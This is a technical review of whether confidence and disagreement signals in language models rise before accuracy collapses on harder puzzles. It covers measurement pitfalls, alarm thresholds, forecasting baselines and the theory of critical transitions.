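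Under this scoring, a missing answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer, including other missing ones, but Bao and colleagues' semantic entropy leaves missing answers out. If a model fails to finish five answers out of seven and the other two agree, its inconsistency is 0.95 but its entropy is zero. Near a collapse, where models may run out of tokens or stop without answering, the treatment of missing answers could determine whether the signal rises or falls. A study should therefore report missing answers separately.

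Generated puzzles are easier to reword. A program can rename the variables in a 3-SAT formula and shuffle its clauses, or relabel the pegs in the Tower of Hanoi, and then translate the answer back. Using a program avoids the risk that a model changes the problem while rewriting it.

### Disagreement on problems the model still solves

Bao and colleagues ran eight models on 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, E2H-AMC and HARP. For each model, they rated a problem's difficulty by the other seven models' failures on it. The table shows the average rank correlation between each signal and difficulty. "Solved" and "failed" refer to the result of the model under study.

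| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, solved | HARP, solved | Both sets, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording inconsistency | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The columns for solved problems matter most, because an advance warning has to appear while the answers are still right. Semantic entropy, solution length and rewording inconsistency all rose with difficulty on these problems too. Rewording inconsistency was 0.89 standard deviations higher on the hardest quarter than on the easiest quarter.

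Solution length did about as well as the two disagreement measures and requires only one answer. But Bao and colleagues treat it as a sign of effort or wordiness rather than confidence. It is also less useful in a sweep because reasoning gets shorter near the collapse.

The result for rewording also holds outside mathematics. On reading comprehension, logic and general knowledge, inconsistency correlated with difficulty at 0.24 to 0.48 in all nine combinations of model and task. But the difficulty ratings are rough. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP.

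These fixed benchmarks contain no collapse to forecast. They also can't show whether disagreement rises steadily or peaks and then falls, because either pattern can produce a positive correlation. The low correlations on failed problems suggest that the signals become much less informative once problems are too hard for the model.

"Solved" also means that the model got the original wording right in a single attempt. The model did this on the complex-number problem, where the correct answer was E, but only two of its seven answers to the reworded versions were right. Its single correct answer therefore didn't show that it was already failing most of the time.

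The same limit applies to any problem with only one right answer. If all of a model's answers are right, they are all the same, so disagreement cannot rise before the accuracy of individual answers falls. It can still rise before the accuracy of a majority vote falls. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and the wrong ones are all different. A majority vote among 40 answers will almost always be right, though 51% of pairs disagree. Disagreement could therefore warn someone who relies on majority votes, but scoring every answer would reveal the problem just as early.

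### The same mistake every time

Disagreement gives no warning when a model makes the same mistake in every attempt. This is the equivalent, across attempts, of committed failure within one response. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 sampled answers all match it in meaning. They tested four models on science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from errors that were not self-consistent with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54.

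The definition guarantees most of that drop. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, and some right answers have slightly more, so the errors can look safer than those answers. Their frequency is more informative. Other errors became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets.

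Reasoning models may be especially prone to this. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each problem, with reasoning on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a problem match. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, this chance is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised it in all ten combinations of test and model size. Because reasoning also reduced the number of errors, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The result held in all nine combinations with enough data.

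GPQA questions have three wrong options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time. Part of such agreement can come from a preference for a certain position in the list of options. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Rewording a question without reordering its options would not reveal this preference.

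Matching errors also distort majority votes. If 30% of a model's answers are right and 50% give the same wrong answer, a large vote will nearly always pick that wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems tested. Voting can also make a collapse look more abrupt. With two possible answers and 41 votes, a fall in single-answer accuracy from 60% to 40% becomes a fall in majority-vote accuracy from about 90% to about 10%.

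A second model can help catch self-consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on one question set and tested them on the other. Classifiers that used only the hidden states of the model under study detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79, and adding a second model's hidden states raised this to 0.79 to 0.88. In a difficulty sweep, though, the second model might collapse at an easier level than the first.

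### Possible shapes across a sweep

How disagreement changes during a collapse depends on how often the wrong answers match. Suppose the model has the same chance p of answering each problem at a given level correctly. If wrong answers never match, pairwise disagreement is 1 − p². If all wrong answers to a problem are the same, it is 2p(1 − p).

| Accuracy of single answers | Disagreement if wrong answers all differ | Disagreement if wrong answers are all the same |
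|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 4% | 4% |
| 90% | 19% | 18% |
| 70% | 51% | 42% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 91% | 42% |
| 10% | 99% | 18% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

Disagreement rises throughout the sweep in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it peaks halfway through the collapse and falls back to zero. The two columns are almost identical down to 90% accuracy, so results from easy levels can't show which shape will follow. If the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, a single reading of 18% disagreement could mean either 90% or 10% accuracy.

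*KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark that measures difficulty by the error rates of human exam takers, warns of a similar problem with disagreement between models. If a share p of models answers a question correctly, the variance of their results is p(1 − p). Using this variance to explain accuracy is circular because it is calculated from accuracy.

A third shape is a flat line. At 50% accuracy, a model might always solve half of the problems and repeat the same wrong answer on each of the others, so disagreement would be zero. If problems moved from the first group to the second as difficulty rose, disagreement would stay at zero while accuracy collapsed.

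There is evidence that disagreement rises with difficulty, at least at first. Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, sampled 40 answers to each problem from four small models on MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The number of different answers increased with difficulty and was higher on problems the models got wrong. But the models solved 75% to 82% of a similar test by majority vote, so most of these problems were probably easier than those at which reasoning collapses. The researchers also fitted a linear regression that predicts a problem's entropy from the hidden state of the question. Its predictions were higher for AIME problems, on which the models' accuracy was 3% to 23%. This suggests that disagreement keeps rising, though the entropy on AIME was predicted, not measured.

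*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used at least 30 samples per question to split models' error into bias, which comes from repeating the same mistake, and variance, which comes from inconsistent answers. On science questions and software tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Total error also rose, so the variance itself must have increased. Models tended to reason longer on harder questions, but difficulty does not explain the whole pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

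Other results fit a pattern in which disagreement peaks and then falls as problems get harder. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of AI agents. On hard tasks, agents that acted consistently were right less often than those that did not. Of 61 consistent cases, 52 were graded wrong, but about 30% of those were rejected only over wording, which leaves about 36 wrong answers. Another 42 hard cases failed every time with at least four different sequences of actions. Consistent and inconsistent failures can therefore both be common at the same difficulty, and an average of disagreement at that level would mix them.

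Disagreement would also fall if a model kept giving up. In the path-finding study by Rameshkumar and colleagues, models often wrongly concluded that a hard network had no path. If a model reached that conclusion in every attempt, its answers would agree perfectly.

Nobody seems to have published how much repeated answers disagree at each difficulty level of a scalable puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues collected about 25 answers at each puzzle size, enough to calculate this, but they published results on accuracy, reasoning length and the position of errors. In their Blocks World test, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks with a temperature of zero but only at 30 with sampling, so between those sizes some sampled answers were right even though the temperature-zero answer was wrong. This hints at disagreement between repeated answers, but the evidence is weak because a temperature-zero result may rest on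 a single answer.

To tell the shapes apart, a study needs several answers to each of many problems, at difficulty levels that extend well past the collapse. For each level, it should report accuracy, pairwise disagreement, the share of missing answers and Althoubi's measure of how often wrong answers match. Disagreement should keep rising past the collapse if matches stay rare, but peak and then fall if they become common. Comparing wrong answers across problems shows why they match, because a model that gives up or falls back on a default gives the same answer to different problems, while a stable mistake is specific to one problem. A study using the Tower of Hanoi needs to vary the starting positions, because the standard puzzle has only one version per size.

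### Answer format

With yes-or-no questions, entropy can't exceed 1 bit, and disagreement between pairs of answers averages at most 50%. A model that guesses at random reaches both limits, but one that always gives the same answer shows no disagreement. Most models that Zhang and colleagues tested called most 75-variable formulas satisfiable. If a model gave that answer every time, its disagreement would stay at zero while its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as density increased.

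Rewriting the problem might not reveal such a default. Zhang and colleagues also turned each formula into an equivalent graph problem and an equivalent packing problem. For most models, verdicts on the different versions agreed more than 80% of the time, even though many of these models were poor at telling satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

Long lists of moves have the opposite problem, because whole answers disagree more often as they get longer, even if the model is equally reliable on every move. Suppose again that a model gets 99% of its Tower of Hanoi moves right. It solves 73% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, so two answers are both right 54% of the time. With eight disks, both are right only 0.6% of the time, and two wrong lists of 255 moves will rarely be identical. Disagreement therefore rises from about 46% to more than 99%. Comparing only the first 31 moves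 at every size would remove this effect of length.

Two different answers to a 3-SAT problem can both be correct. A random formula with 30 variables has about 6,500 solutions on average at 3 clauses per variable, but only about 53 at 4.2. Correct answers therefore have fewer ways to differ as the formulas get harder, which could hide a rise in uncertainty. One remedy is to use a solver to find the variables that have the same value in every solution and compare the answers only on those.

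Another option is to sort answers by whether they work, but the signal then restates accuracy. Arana and colleagues did this for tasks such as writing a sentence without digits. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.96 on those tasks, compared with 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on grade-school mathematics. The high score is partly circular, because the same pass-or-fail checks were used to calculate entropy and to define an error.

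### Samples per level

The compute required depends on the number of answers per problem. The table assumes that there are 400 problems per level and that no two wrong answers to the same problem match. The last two columns show how often at least two answers to a problem would differ.

| Answers per problem | Answers per level | Disagreement seen at 98% accuracy | Disagreement seen at 90% accuracy |
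|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10% | 41% |
| 7 | 2,800 | 13% | 52% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 18% | 65% |
| 30 | 12,000 | 45% | 96% |
| 40 | 16,000 | 55% | 99% |

Generating five answers of 10,000 tokens each for 400 problems takes 20 million tokens per difficulty level. Rewording the problems uses more tokens if a model has to write and check each new version.

When estimating average pairwise disagreement at a difficulty level, adding problems helps at least as much as sampling more answers per problem. At 98% accuracy, two answers to each of 1,000 problems give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as do five answers to each of 400. Measuring entropy or how often wrong answers match requires more answers per problem.

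Disagreement is also not noticeably more sensitive than accuracy when an answer key is available. Suppose accuracy falls from 98% at one level to 94% at the next, and the model answers 100 problems five times at each level. Disagreement rises from 4% to 12%, which is 3.3 times the standard error of the difference. The fall in accuracy on the same answers is 3.2 times its standard error. In a sweep of generated problems, a program can check every answer, so disagreement is worth reporting only if it adds information that accuracy doesn't provide.

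Comparing repeated short answers can still be a better way to detect errors than asking a model for its confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on 270 questions. Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, while semantic entropy from ten answers reached 0.88 but used about 14 times as many tokens. Stated confidence reached 0.72 after about 200 tokens of reasoning, which used nearly the same number of tokens as the ten answers. However, the most common of the ten answers was right only 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the answers given after reasoning.

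Yeom and colleagues predict each problem's entropy from the hidden state of the question and sample more answers when the predicted entropy is high. This used up to 77% fewer tokens than sampling 40 answers for every problem, with similar accuracy. But the method takes the fewest samples on easy problems, where an advance warning would have to appear, so a difficulty sweep should use the same number of samples at every level.

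## Testing whether a signal rises before accuracy falls

Most confidence signals change somewhat with difficulty. To test whether one gives advance warning, an evaluator can set an alarm threshold, measure how far before the collapse the signal crosses it, and check whether the signal predicts accuracy at the next difficulty level better than simpler information does.

Suppose a model answers 400 new problems at each of six difficulty levels. It answers every problem twice and states its confidence with the first answer. Accuracy is the share of first answers that are correct, and disagreement is the share of problems on which the two answers differ. All the numbers in this example are invented.

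| Level | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Answer disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

A logistic curve fitted to the accuracies puts the collapse point at level 4.1. At level 5, confidence is still 74 points above accuracy. A gap that large is realistic, since *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports gaps of 60 to 78 points on a ten-choice test where the models got 16% to 29% right.

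### Step 1: setting the alarm

The alarm should go off when the signal differs from its value on easy problems by more than chance would explain. The evaluator must decide beforehand which levels count as easy and how many false alarms are acceptable. Here, only level 1 counts as easy, and the acceptable false-alarm rate is 1% for each later level, or at most 5% for the whole sweep.

Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.08 across problems. The difference between two averages of 400 problems then has a standard error of 0.0057. Chance produces a fall of more than 2.33 standard errors 1% of the time, so the alarm goes off if average confidence drops below 0.957, which is 0.013 less than its level-1 value. Average confidence is 0.96 at level 2, just above this threshold, and falls to 0.93 at level 3, which triggers the alarm.

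At level 1, the two answers disagree on 8 of the 400 problems. An exact test on the counts sets the alarm threshold at 22 disagreements, a rate of 0.055. At level 2, the answers disagree on 32 problems, which sets off the disagreement alarm one level before the confidence alarm.

The same test can also set an alarm for accuracy. The model gets 8 problems wrong at level 1, which puts the alarm at 22 wrong answers. It gets 20 wrong at level 2 and 48 at level 3, so accuracy triggers its alarm at level 3, the same level as stated confidence.

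Disagreement seems to do better than accuracy, but it uses twice as many answers. If the evaluator scores both answers to every problem, the 3-point fall in accuracy at level 2 is at least 2.6 times its standard error, and the accuracy alarm also goes off there.

The 1% rate covers only sampling error. A signal can also change for reasons unrelated to failure, such as longer prompts. To measure how often this happens, the evaluator needs sweeps in which accuracy never collapses, such as 2-SAT formulas for a model that solves them all, or puzzles for a model that can run code.

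*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) has a good design for such a test, though it studies collapses during training rather than as problems get harder. Its agents can lose all ability at their task when training also rewards them for accurate predictions. The researchers used four collapsed runs to set an alarm rule that included a fall in entropy, then applied it unchanged to other runs. The rule detected all three new collapses, 73, 53 and 13 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 40%.

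### Step 2: measuring the lead

The lead is the distance from the level where the alarm goes off to the collapse point. In the example it is 4.1 − 3 = 1.1 levels for stated confidence and 4.1 − 2 = 2.1 levels for disagreement.

The lead is the distance between the first difficulty level that triggers the alarm and the collapse point, and both are uncertain. The bootstrap, the resampling method used for the collapse point, can account for both uncertainties if each round also recalculates the alarm threshold, finds the first level that triggers the alarm, and records the lead.

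With 400 problems per level, the collapse point stays between about 4.0 and 4.2 in 95% of rounds. The level where the alarm goes off varies much more. Confidence at level 2 is close enough to the alarm threshold to trigger the alarm in about 3 of 10 rounds, which makes the lead 2.1 levels instead of 1.1. The 95% interval for the lead is about 1.0 to 2.2 levels. The disagreement alarm goes off at level 2 in about 9 of 10 rounds and at level 3 in the rest, so its interval is almost the same. If the two signals vary independently, disagreement triggers its alarm first in only about two thirds of rounds. Adding levels between 1 and 4 would separate the signals better.

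The bootstrap also leaves out differences between runs. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a list. Every model whose limit they could locate lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth the list length at which the model failed. When they repeated a whole scan of the same model, its limit could differ between scans by 20% to 30%, two or three times the width of the collapse. If a study measured confidence in one scan and accuracy in another, this difference could easily make confidence appear to change before accuracy fell.

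Small changes to the prompt matter even more. One model in the study counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Asking for a confidence estimate also changes the prompt, so the evaluator should measure accuracy with that request included.

The method for locating the collapse also affects the interval. *PhasePilot* (Cao, Li and colleagues) varied the number of worked examples in a prompt and looked for the point where accuracy jumped. On one curve, its own method put the jump at 8.0 examples, with an interval from 6.5 to 9.8, and a standard change-point method put it at 7.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 11.0. This comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, but it is a good reason to choose a method before looking at the signal.

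### Step 3: forecasting the next level

An early warning is of little use if the user could have made the same forecast without it. Evaluators with an answer key can extrapolate from the accuracy they have measured so far, so they need a signal that improves on that forecast. Users without an answer key can't measure accuracy, but they can usually see how big a problem is, so they need a signal that improves on a forecast from problem size alone.

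The table shows the evaluator's comparison for the six-level example. Each forecast assumes that the latest change from one level to the next will repeat. Forecasts from confidence treat confidence as a probability of success, and forecasts from disagreement convert disagreement to accuracy by assuming that wrong answers never match.

| Level forecast | Actual accuracy | Forecast from accuracy | Forecast from stated confidence | Forecast from disagreement |
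|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The forecasts for level 4 matter most, because accuracy is still 88% when the evaluator makes them. All three are much too high. The forecast from disagreement is off by 25 points, the one from accuracy by 26, and the one from stated confidence by 35, so disagreement adds practically nothing to accuracy. From level 5 on, forecasts from both disagreement and stated confidence are far worse than those from accuracy.

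The choice of curve affects these results more than the choice of signal. Extrapolating log-odds instead lowers the forecast for level 4 to 0.74 when it is based on accuracy and to 0.72 when it is based on disagreement. A study should therefore choose the curve in advance and use the same one for the signal and the baseline.

A sweep also contains only one collapse, however many problems it has. To show that a signal improves forecasts, a study needs many sweeps across different puzzles and models. It can then fit one forecast to accuracy alone and another to accuracy plus the signal, and compare their errors on sweeps not used for fitting.

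Extrapolating accuracy may work well when failures come from many small errors. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), language models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with an explicit algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, even though the tower stayed the same size, and a formula based on accumulating small errors fitted the curve. Forecasting the collapse would be harder than fitting it afterward, but the formula could be tested by fitting it to short lists of moves and predicting accuracy on longer ones.

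Extrapolating accuracy would give hardly any warning on counting tasks, because accuracy in Dai and Fan's data stays near 100% almost until the collapse, apart from isolated slips. A confidence signal that began to change earlier would be much more useful there than in the six-level example.

Suppose a user has no answers with which to check the first model's accuracy, but knows that a second model, which collapses one level later, has accuracies of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.55 and 0.12. While using the first model at level 3, the user would forecast 88% accuracy at level 4 from problem size alone, but the true figure is 55%.

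Whether stated confidence improves this forecast depends on the second model's confidence at each level. If it was 0.93 at level 4, just before that model's accuracy fell to 55%, then the first model's 0.93 at level 3 gives a correct forecast of 55% at the next level. But if the second model's confidence was also 0.93 at level 3, confidence reflects only the size of the problem, and the forecast is still 88%. The 0.93 is too high as a probability, but that doesn't matter here because the user only compares it with an earlier record.

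The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* is a practical version of this comparison. It calculates how often the model succeeded on the 50 past tasks most similar to the new one in content and stated confidence. This corrects consistent overconfidence on familiar tasks. At a new difficulty level, though, the most similar tasks would come from easier levels, so the estimate would probably be too high just before a collapse.

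A confidence signal can predict failure better than puzzle size only if it reflects the limits of the particular model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that hidden states recorded before the model answers predict its success better than human difficulty ratings do. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that hidden states also predict success better than the size of a generated puzzle.

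### High AUROC from difficulty alone

Suppose a test has two levels with 100 problems each. Accuracy is 95% at the easy level and 5% at the hard one. Confidence is 0.9 on every easy problem and 0.8 on every hard problem.

Of the 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 95 × 95 = 9,025 and the wrong answer in 25. The other 950 pairs come from within a level and are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (9,025 + 475) / 10,000 = 0.95, although it is 0.5 within each level because confidence here depends only on the level.

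Such a signal is still useful when difficulty is hard to see, as with word problems that have no obvious size. A user could send all 100 problems with a confidence of 0.8 to a stronger model, including the 95 that the original model would have failed. The signal doesn't help find the 5 failures among the easy problems, and it adds nothing for a user who can already see the number of disks.

Pooled AUROC can also favour the wrong signal. If every problem in the six-level example has the average values for its level, the pooled AUROC is 0.94 for stated confidence and 0.93 for disagreement. Confidence scores higher because it falls at every level, while disagreement dips at the end. But disagreement triggers its alarm earlier and gives better forecasts. A study should report AUROC separately for each level and judge advance warning by the alarm's lead and the quality of the forecasts.

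### Measures that depend on the failure rate

Some measures improve as failures become more common, even if the signal stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones at every difficulty level. Its precision, the percentage of its flags that are correct, would rise from 24% where 5% of answers are wrong to 86% where half are wrong. Precision would therefore rise steeply as accuracy collapses, although the monitor works equally well throughout. The precision-recall score that Thoria and colleagues use has the same problem, because the score expected from random flagging equals the failure rate.

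AUROC is unstable on easy levels because there are few wrong answers. At level 1 of the example, with 8 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.10. At level 4, with 180 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.025. A rise from 0.65 to 0.75 between these levels could easily be due to chance. The alarm uses the signal's average value because it is much more precise than AUROC on easy levels.

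### Truncated answers and thresholds chosen afterwards

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) shows how much the details of a test can matter. It reports a preregistered replication of a study by Zhao. The method stops a model's reasoning after each step, samples five short continuations and computes the entropy of their answers. It flags a response as reliable if this entropy never rises from one step to the next.

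The flag picked out more accurate responses from ordinary models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, flagged responses were right more often than the others, by 10 points on GSM8K and 27 points on MATH-500. But on MATH-500, the flag marked only 3 of 500 responses from a model trained on R1's reasoning. The estimated benefit for that model ranges from −26 to +78 points, which is too wide to show whether the flag works. The number of times entropy rose still predicted wrong answers in every test. A graded signal can therefore remain useful on a different model when a fixed threshold doesn't, and the same could happen between difficulty levels.

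Token limits can cause a collapse in accuracy that looks like a reasoning failure. A limit of 512 tokens cut off 45% of the Qwen model's responses to MATH-500, while a limit of 4,096 cut off 0.4%. The R1-trained model scored only 34% on grade-school problems because many of its responses reached a 600-token limit. Models with hidden reasoning can also run out of tokens without any visible sign. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes a preliminary run in which such a model used up its output budget before giving a visible answer.

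Harder problems need longer answers, so more responses reach the token limit and get cut off as difficulty rises. Reasoning that stops early may not have settled on an answer, which can raise its measured uncertainty just as its accuracy falls. Repeating a few difficulty levels with a higher limit is a simple way to check for this. When Cochran raised the limit from 600 to 1,280 tokens, the share of truncated responses fell from 36% to 3%. The total drop in entropy predicted right answers at least as well as before, so truncation did not produce that result.

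Cochran also found a problem with using the same samples for the signal and the score. The same five answers determined both the final entropy and, by majority vote, whether the response counted as right. Scoring the original response instead lowered the AUROC of the final entropy from 0.77 to 0.70 in a smaller run. In the six-level example, the evaluator could avoid this overlap by measuring disagreement on two extra answers and accuracy on a third.

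Choosing the alarm level after seeing the results can make any signal look better. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* uses an entropy threshold to decide when to sample more answers. It reports the best of 40 thresholds, chosen and evaluated on the same 151 problems, and acknowledges that this makes the result optimistic. In the six-level example, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% per level moves the confidence alarm only from 0.957 to 0.961, but level 2 then triggers it and the lead grows from 1.1 levels to 2.1. Either rate would be reasonable, so the evaluator has to choose one before the sweep.

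### Studies that look for a lead

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that plots a confidence signal through an accuracy collapse and tests whether the signal changes first. Shojaee and colleagues come close by plotting reasoning length beside accuracy, but length starts to fall at about the point where accuracy collapses, and they did not test whether it falls first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) plots confidence over four levels of arithmetic for a diffusion language model, which fills in the words of an answer in any order. Average confidence in the answer fell from about 0.99 to 0.55, a much larger change than in the invented example, but showing that confidence falls before accuracy would require comparing the two at the same levels.

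*Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, a preprint by Pendyala, analysed 1,994 responses from 237 conversations. Its "instability score" compares the failures in the last few responses with those over a longer stretch. Across eleven settings, a failure within the next five responses was 1.11 to 1.58 times as likely when the score was in its top quarter as when it was in its bottom quarter.

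Pendyala also found that high scores persist from one response to the next, and takes this as evidence of a real unstable phase. But neighbouring scores share most of their data. With windows of 7 and 20 responses, completely random failures would give the score's first component a correlation of 0.83 between neighbours, and Pendyala reports 0.80 for the full score. In two other settings, the expected correlations are 0.77 and 0.85, and the reported ones are 0.75 and 0.85. The formula would therefore produce this persistence without any unstable phase. The higher risk of failure may be real, but the score is calculated from earlier failures, so it is more like a record of accuracy than a confidence signal.

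Studies of single attempts have tested more directly whether a signal warns of failure in advance. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models research questions that required many web searches and asked for their confidence after every step. At the end of an attempt, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals did not help.

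Li and colleagues think this is because the models often change direction. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts included at least one explicit change of approach, so confidence measured halfway through often applied to an approach that the model later abandoned. Confidence became more informative after the last change. Using the final confidence to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening midway.

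*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) reports that attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text, typically rose only 2 to 4 tokens, or a few words, before text reasoning broke down. Once a related score passed its threshold, the chance of a breakdown was above 85%, but this figure is a precision, so it means little without the share of all attempts that break down.

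*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) comes closest to the three-step test. Sourav and Balwani gave five models satisfiability problems at five levels of difficulty. A program sorted each sentence of the reasoning by its function, such as planning, assigning values, checking clauses or backtracking. They then combined features such as how often the model repeated the same pattern into a score. They set the alarm using each model's correct responses to half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

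| Model | Wrong answers flagged before the final answer | Median lead (sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 |

Sourav and Balwani report these long leads but acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms. Their other results suggest there were many. Llama3-8B's wrong responses averaged about 40 sentences in one comparison and began the final answer about three quarters of the way through, so an alarm 23 sentences before the final answer would come in roughly the first quarter of the response. The score separated right from wrong responses better than chance only near the end, so alarms that early would probably go off for many right answers too. On formulas without a solution, the text before the final answer gave almost no warning, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57.

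The study also can't show whether a signal changes before accuracy falls as problems get harder, because it rescales every feature separately for each model and difficulty level. This makes responses at different levels comparable, but it removes the changes between levels that this test needs. The unscaled averages for correct responses at each level would be more useful. Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B fell below 30% accuracy on the harder levels, while Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% throughout. If the averages shifted before accuracy fell in the first two models but stayed steady in Qwen3-14B, that would be evidence of advance warning, though from a pattern in the reasoning rather than a confidence signal.

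## Whether the theory of critical transitions predicts a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists have a general theory of why some systems should give a warning before they collapse. Such a system is like a ball in a valley, constantly pushed around by small shocks. If the valley slowly flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back after each shock. It moves further from the bottom, and its position at any moment is more like its position a moment earlier. At the tipping point, the valley disappears and the ball rolls away.

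This slower recovery is called critical slowing down. Its two measurable signs are rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the correlation between a quantity and its own earlier values. If the theory applied to language models, similar signs should appear at difficulty levels below the one where reasoning collapses.

### The one-variable case

Let x be the ball's distance from the bottom of the valley. Over a short time dt, it changes by

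dx = −kx dt + s dW,

where k is the recovery rate, s is the strength of the noise and dW is a random shock. While k stays constant, the variance of x is s²/(2k), and two values of x a time t apart have a correlation of e^(−kt). Both rise as k falls.

For the standard kind of tipping point, k is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to that point. The table assumes that k starts at 1 and that s is 1.

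| Share of the way to the tipping point | Recovery rate k | Variance | Correlation over one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.90 |

Most of the rise comes late, so a warning needs a lot of data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used these formulas to forecast that a major system of ocean currents will collapse between 2037 and 2109. They calculated that, with 50 years of data per estimate, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 55% of the way to the tipping point. From about 85% of the way, noise will on average tip the system within another 50 years, too soon for the warning to help.

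The theory has strict conditions. Lade and Gross (2011), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions*, assume a system at rest apart from small shocks, with an outside influence that changes much more slowly than the system recovers. The system must also lose stability gradually. Even then, sparse data can make the warning late. In a simulated fishery with one measurement per year, the variance rose only during or after the collapse.

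### Where the warning fails

A large enough shock can push the ball out of a valley that has not flattened. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, argue that such collapses give no warning, though a warning can seem to appear. They simulated 20,000 runs of a system with only one stable state, so it could not tip into another, and kept the few hundred runs with a large chance excursion. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just before those excursions, because a large excursion moves quickly in one direction, which briefly raises both measures.

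*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes the same bias in historical records of systems that collapsed by chance. A study that examines confidence signals only in models that collapsed could have this bias too.

Fluctuations can also shrink before a collapse. If the valley gets narrower but no deeper, its sides get steeper, so k rises and the variance falls. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) simulated an animal population losing territory. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, which would normally suggest growing stability, but all 5,000 simulated populations died out.

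By contrast, *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes systems that slow down and recover without collapsing. As these systems change smoothly from one state to another, their variance rises to a maximum and then falls.

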